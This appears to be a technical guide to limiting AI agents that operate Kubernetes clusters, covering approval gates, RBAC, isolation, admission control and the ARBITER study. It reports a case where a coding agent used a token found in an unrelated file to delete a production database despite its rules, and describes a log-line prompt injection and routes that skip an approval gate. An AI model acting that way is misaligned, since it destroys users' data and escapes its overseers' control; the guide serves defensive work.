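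An unattended run can fail closed in several ways, which suit different jobs. Snowflake recommends default approvals for overnight tasks and accepts that a task may stall at a prompt, because that is "safer than auto-approving a runaway agent". It suggests running a new task once by hand and approving the tools it needs to avoid stalls. HolmesGPT refuses the command, so the agent can continue and finish its report, but the model may also try another way to make the change. Anthropic's auto mode ends the process after three blocks in a row or twenty in total if there is no person to ask. This stops a model that keeps trying, but it leaves the diagnosis unfinished.

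Podala Narasimha's design offers a way to avoid much of this trade-off. It pairs every tool that makes a change directly with one that only proposes the change, for example by opening a pull request, a proposed edit to the team's stored configuration. The agent can use the second kind at night without approval. In the morning, Alice finds a diff to review, and nothing has changed in the meantime. An outage that can't wait until morning would still require waking somebody to approve the fix.

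The gate shouldn't use the presence of a terminal to determine whether a person is there, since some automated systems provide one too. An explicit setting is better, and the gate should reject the command if nobody answers within the time limit.

In MCP server mode, kubectl-ai can't rely on a person at its own terminal to approve commands. A client such as Claude or Cursor runs the model and calls kubectl-ai's tools, so any approval prompt has to come from the client. This division is explicit in KubeAid, another MCP server for Kubernetes. Its start-up flags determine which actions are possible, and it marks destructive tools with a hint that makes Claude Desktop ask the person about each risky action.

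If Alice gets tired of approving `get` and clicks "always allow" for kubectl-ai's general kubectl tool, she may also have approved every deletion proposed in later conversations. With external tools turned on, kubectl-ai's server also passes on tools from other MCP servers, which can include tools for databases and file systems. kubectl-ai can also serve clients over HTTP, so the client might be a script that never shows anyone a prompt. A team that offers the server to its engineers should therefore try a harmless change in a test cluster from each client they use, to see whether a prompt appears.

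## Limits that hold when the gate fails: permissions, admission control and isolation

An approval gate checks only the tool calls that the agent's program passes to it. A script that the agent started, a plugin, or an MCP client with no approval prompt can reach the cluster without going through the gate. The API server checks every request against the permissions of the credential used, whichever program sent it, so those permissions still limit the damage when the gate fails or never runs.

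A widely reported case from April 2026 shows how much the damage an agent can do depends on its credential, although it happened at a hosting company and not in a Kubernetes cluster. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* describes the case based on the account of the founder of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software. An agent in Cursor was working in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its latest backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

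The agent had found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The founder had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't known that it could also delete volumes. Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation. The founder later confirmed that PocketOS had its data back.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but the agent broke them. A token that could only manage domains would still have prevented the deletion. Alice's kubeconfig can also give the agent more access than she expects, for example if it contains a production context alongside the test context she meant the agent to use.

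### Isolating the process and its network

Isolation comes first because it determines which credentials and addresses the agent's commands can reach. On a laptop, Alice can run the agent in a container whose only kubeconfig file is for the agent's account. Her own kubeconfig, her cloud keys and her file of remembered approvals stay outside. A command inside the container can't switch to the production context because the file doesn't contain one. No check in the cluster could prevent that switch, because switching contexts only edits a local file.

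An agent inside the cluster needs more care, especially if it runs programs the model wrote. An ordinary container shares its node's kernel, so a single kernel flaw may let a program escape. Podala Narasimha therefore runs generated code in a fresh sandbox for each session, without a service account token. The sandbox uses gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the program and the node's own, or Kata Containers, which gives each pod a small virtual machine.

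Podala Narasimha's network rules also make the gate hard to skip. The agent's pods can reach only the cluster's name service, a gateway that checks tool calls, and the model's address. The tool servers behind the gateway hold the Kubernetes credentials, so a script that the agent starts has no route to the API server and no token to use there. Ordinary Kubernetes network rules filter by IP address, and the addresses of outside services change, so this setup needs filtering by host name. He found host-name filtering built into Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes in late 2026, but not into Amazon's.

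People forget that a program on a cloud machine can also fetch the machine's own cloud credentials from the metadata service. The article *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs*, from the training company KodeKloud, recommends blocking all outgoing traffic by default, and traffic to the metadata service in particular. Its sample policy blocks the metadata addresses but leaves the rest of the internet open, so a team that copies it gets much less protection than the article recommends.

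None of this stops data from leaving through the model's own address, because the program has to send the model whatever the agent reads.

A separate cluster provides the most thorough isolation, where the work allows it. Billey (2026), in *Can An AI Agent Debug Kubernetes?*, tried k8sgpt, kubectl-ai and kagent on a local cluster he had broken in five ways, and one of them repaired it on its own. A bad repair could have damaged only a copy of a demo shop.

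### A read-only account

The API server next enforces RBAC on any request that reaches it. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that a new service account outside the system namespace starts with almost no permissions. Roles can only add permissions because RBAC has no deny rules, so an administrator keeps an agent from doing something by never granting it the permission.

This role covers Alice's diagnosis:

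```
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: agent-reader
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

A second object, a RoleBinding, gives the role to the agent's service account. The API server then treats the commands from the restarting-pod example, and a few others, as follows:

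| Command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods -n shop` | Runs | The role covers pods |
| `kubectl describe pod checkout-1 -n shop` | Runs | The role covers pods and events |
| `kubectl logs checkout-1 -n shop --previous` | Runs | The role covers `pods/log` |
| `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout -n shop` | Refused | Needs patch on Deployments |
| `kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml`, to raise the memory limit | Refused | Needs patch on Deployments |
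| `kubectl get secret payment-key -n shop` | Refused | The role leaves out Secrets |
| `kubectl rollout history deployment/checkout -n shop` | Refused | Reads ReplicaSets, which the role leaves out |

The last refusal is unnecessary, and Alice can fix it by adding one resource to the role. Otherwise the role allows and blocks much the same commands as a good static filter would, without parsing any of them. The API server checks the request that kubectl sends, so it doesn't matter where the model put a flag or whether the change came from a plugin. If `check-health.sh` tries to restart a service, that step fails too.

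A gate could rely on these refusals instead of doing as much of its own classification. It would run each kubectl command with the read-only account and prompt Alice only when the API server refuses a change. This would avoid most missed and needless prompts for changes to the cluster. It wouldn't work for changes to Alice's laptop, or for whole shell lines, because the first half of a line may have run before the API server refuses the second. If the API server refuses a request for a Secret, the gate should probably not offer Alice the chance to approve it.

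Kubernetes also comes with ready-made roles. The `view` role allows reading most objects in a namespace but not Secrets, because their contents can include service account credentials. The `edit` role gives access to Secrets and lets its holder run pods as any service account in the namespace, which makes it riskier than it looks for an agent that makes repairs. Permissions from several roles add up, so one broad binding undoes the limits of a narrow one without any warning. KodeKloud suggests listing what the agent must not be able to do and checking the list with `kubectl auth can-i` in the team's automated tests, so that a change that grants any of those permissions fails the tests.

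### Granting write access after the yes

RBAC either allows a request or doesn't. It can't make a request wait for approval, and it can't allow scaling to ten replicas while blocking scaling to zero. If the agent's account may patch the checkout Deployment, the API server will accept that patch at any time, whether or not Alice approved it.

KubeIntellect's service account has separate sets of permissions for reading, writing, running commands in pods, and managing namespaces. An operator enables the last three individually, and KubeIntellect recommends leaving `exec` off in production because it would expose the key for the tool's language model. Once the operator enables writing, the account holds those rights permanently, and only KubeIntellect's own code requires approval before a change. If that code failed to ask while namespace management was off, a command could delete the storage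 claim with Alice's orders but not the shop namespace.

Alice can fill the gap by keeping write permission away from the agent until she has approved something:

1. The agent's commands run with the read-only account.
2. When the model proposes a change, the gate shows Alice the prompt.
3. If she approves, a separate process runs exactly that command with a second account, using a token that expires within minutes.
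4. The agent receives the output but never the token.

If the gate wrongly classed a command as harmless, the command would run under the first account and the API server would refuse it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway forwards an approved call with a new token that identifies both the user and the agent. The tool server then permits only actions that both are allowed to take.

Binding a write role to the agent for ten minutes is simpler but less restrictive, since the agent can then make any change the role permits, including changes Alice never saw. The program that creates the binding must also have those permissions itself, or a special right to grant them, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

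The second account's role should be narrow, but RBAC can't restrict which fields of a Deployment a patch changes. KodeKloud's example role, meant only for restarts, allows get and patch on two named Deployments, so it also allows changing the image or setting the replicas to zero. Limiting the account to restarts requires either a typed tool that holds the credential or a check of the patch's contents.

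### Admission control

Admission control performs that check after RBAC has accepted a change. In the first of its two phases, controllers may modify the object, and in the second, others validate the result. A rejection in either phase stops the whole request. Reads skip admission control, so it can't keep an agent from listing Secrets or printing a log full of addresses. Only RBAC and the tools can limit those reads.

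Kubernetes already uses admission control to reject the deletion of three system namespaces, but a namespace like `shop` gets no such protection until an administrator adds a rule. Podala Narasimha gives a sample for agents, which amounts to this:

```
Covers     creating, updating and deleting Deployments and StatefulSets
Applies    if the account is a service account in the namespace "agents"
Rejects    changes in control-plane namespaces and in "agents" itself
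Rejects    all deletions
Rejects    setting the number of replicas to zero
```

The rule identifies agents by account name, so it has no effect on an agent that uses Alice's kubeconfig. A team would have to extend it even for Podala Narasimha's own design, because the tool servers there make the requests from accounts in another namespace, and the printed sample doesn't match those accounts. The sample also doesn't cover storage claims or namespaces, which RBAC would have to protect. A team that adapts the sample should test its last line with both `kubectl scale` and an edited file, because the two send the new replica count in different ways.

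Admission control has no "ask" outcome either, but it can require proof that somebody has already approved. EarlyWatch (2026), an early-stage open-source project, has a check that rejects a request unless the object carries a valid digital signature made with an approver's private key. The check would also reject an unsigned request that skipped the agent's gate, provided the agent can't reach the key. The signature covers only the path that identifies the object, not the proposed change. If Alice signs the checkout Deployment so that the agent can restart it, the same signature could also allow a later image change. This matters less for deletions, because the approver has only the object to approve.

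### A design that assumes the agent is hostile

Podala Narasimha combines these layers on the assumption that an attacker fully controls the model's choices. Every tool call goes through the gateway, which identifies the agent and the user, checks the arguments as well as the tool's name, and limits how often each tool runs. If an agent's repairs to one object keep failing, or don't improve the alert that triggered them, the gateway's rules hand the incident to a person. How much the agent may do alone depends on the environment:

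| What the tool does | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Proposes a change, as a pull request or dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges the pull request |
| Makes a change | Automatic | Notify | Needs approval |
| Deletes | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

The table is a sensible starting point because it requires approval only where a mistake would do the most harm. Its sample policies are stricter than the table itself. The admission rule rejects an agent's deletion of a Deployment in every environment, and the gateway's sample rule allows restarts and scaling only in production namespaces, with approval, and refuses them in development. A team that wants the table's behaviour has to write its own rules.

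Podala Narasimha evaluated the design only on paper, using four hypothetical attacks and a grid that sets ten kinds of threat against the design's layers. In one attack, an attacker writes a log line to instruct agents to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero. One agent reads the log and passes a summary to a planning agent. If the planning agent proposes the change, the gateway denies it, and admission control would reject it if the gateway failed.

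That works for zero replicas because two rules cover that case. The cut from 30 nginx replicas to 3 would pass both rules, and only the person at the prompt could stop it. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can't judge whether a permitted action is wise. He proposes an experiment that would count successful attacks with no controls, with each layer alone and with all layers together. Nobody has run it yet, so the grid still records one author's judgement.

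### ARBITER: four actions and a budget

Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, built and measured a narrower system. ARBITER watches how quickly an application answers its users and proposes a repair when response times exceed a target. A planner, either fixed rules or a single call to a language model, receives a structured summary of the problem and returns one action from a list of four:

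| Action | Most it may change |
|---|---|
| Add copies of a service | 1 replica |
| Raise a service's CPU allowance | 0.1 CPU |
| Evict a pod so that it moves to another node | 1 pod |
| Return a Deployment to its earlier image | No added capacity |

ARBITER's planner can't change the cluster directly. Ordinary code checks that each action is well formed, on the allowed list, within budget and not aimed at a protected target. Just before execution, it also checks the namespace's resource quota, how many pods may safely be down, and how many other repairs are running. For the first two actions, ARBITER saves the old values and restores them if the pods become less healthy. It takes the namespace from its own configuration, which proved useful because the models sometimes wrote the wrong one.

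Each action also carries a confidence value, and an action below a threshold needs a person's approval. The threshold is 0.85 by default and 0.95 in the version that Habibi and Leon-Garcia deployed. When the planner is a model, the confidence comes from the model's own output, so it has the same weakness as any label a model gives its own actions. The experiments don't show how well the threshold works, because every action in them required approval, whatever its confidence.

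Habibi and Leon-Garcia ran ARBITER on a four-node cluster with two demonstration applications. They compared it with Kubernetes' built-in autoscaler, which adds replicas when CPU use rises:

| Fault, five runs each | Autoscaler | ARBITER with fixed rules | ARBITER with Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty image that uses much CPU | Added copies of the faulty image every time | Restored the old image 5 times | Not run live |
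| Faulty image that is slow but uses little CPU | Never acted | Restored the old image 5 times | Not run live |
| Slow service behind the front end | Never acted on that service | Acted on it 5 times | Acted on it 5 times |

ARBITER took about 80 seconds to repair either image fault. With the slow image, the application handled 398 requests a second under ARBITER and 183 under the autoscaler. But choosing the right service didn't always make the application faster. In the third test, the slowest 1 percent of requests took at least 4.39 seconds in the median run with Sonnet, compared with 3.12 with the autoscaler and 2.39 with the fixed rules.

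The safety checks allowed 77 of 78 recorded model outputs and denied one, a request for three more replicas when the limit was one. They also rejected all 11 inputs that Habibi and Leon-Garcia wrote to break the rules, such as deleting a namespace or adding 99 replicas. These rejections confirm that the checks work as written. They don't show how often an attack would fail, because none of the inputs was a harmful action that stays within the rules, such as rolling back a healthy Deployment.

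The approval step stayed on throughout the experiments, but the test program automatically approved every plan that passed the checks so that the runs would be repeatable. The experiments therefore support limits on what a model can propose, but they do not show whether a human reviewer adds anything or whether ARBITER would be safe without one.

The limits also rule out useful repairs. ARBITER has no action for a restart or a higher memory limit, the two changes Alice's agent proposed. A team could add both, with a budget for each, but it would have to foresee every kind of repair it wants.

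### Which layer limits which failure

A team whose agent still uses a person's kubeconfig should probably start with the read-only account. It needs only a few short files and helps with every failure below except careless approval, where protection depends on the account that carries out approved changes.

| Failure of the gate | Layer that limits it | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Missed prompt: the gate runs a restart without asking | RBAC: the read-only account can't patch the Deployment | Changes to the machine the agent runs on, within its container |
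| Careless yes: Alice approves a harmful change | A narrow write role, admission control, and budgets like ARBITER's | Any harmful change that the rules permit |
| Skipped gate: a script or another client contacts the API server directly | Network isolation, then RBAC | Use of any stronger credential that the process can read |
| Disclosure by reading: a log or a Secret reaches the model | RBAC for Secrets, removal of sensitive data in the tool for logs, and network rules against other destinations | The model's provider receives whatever remains in the output |
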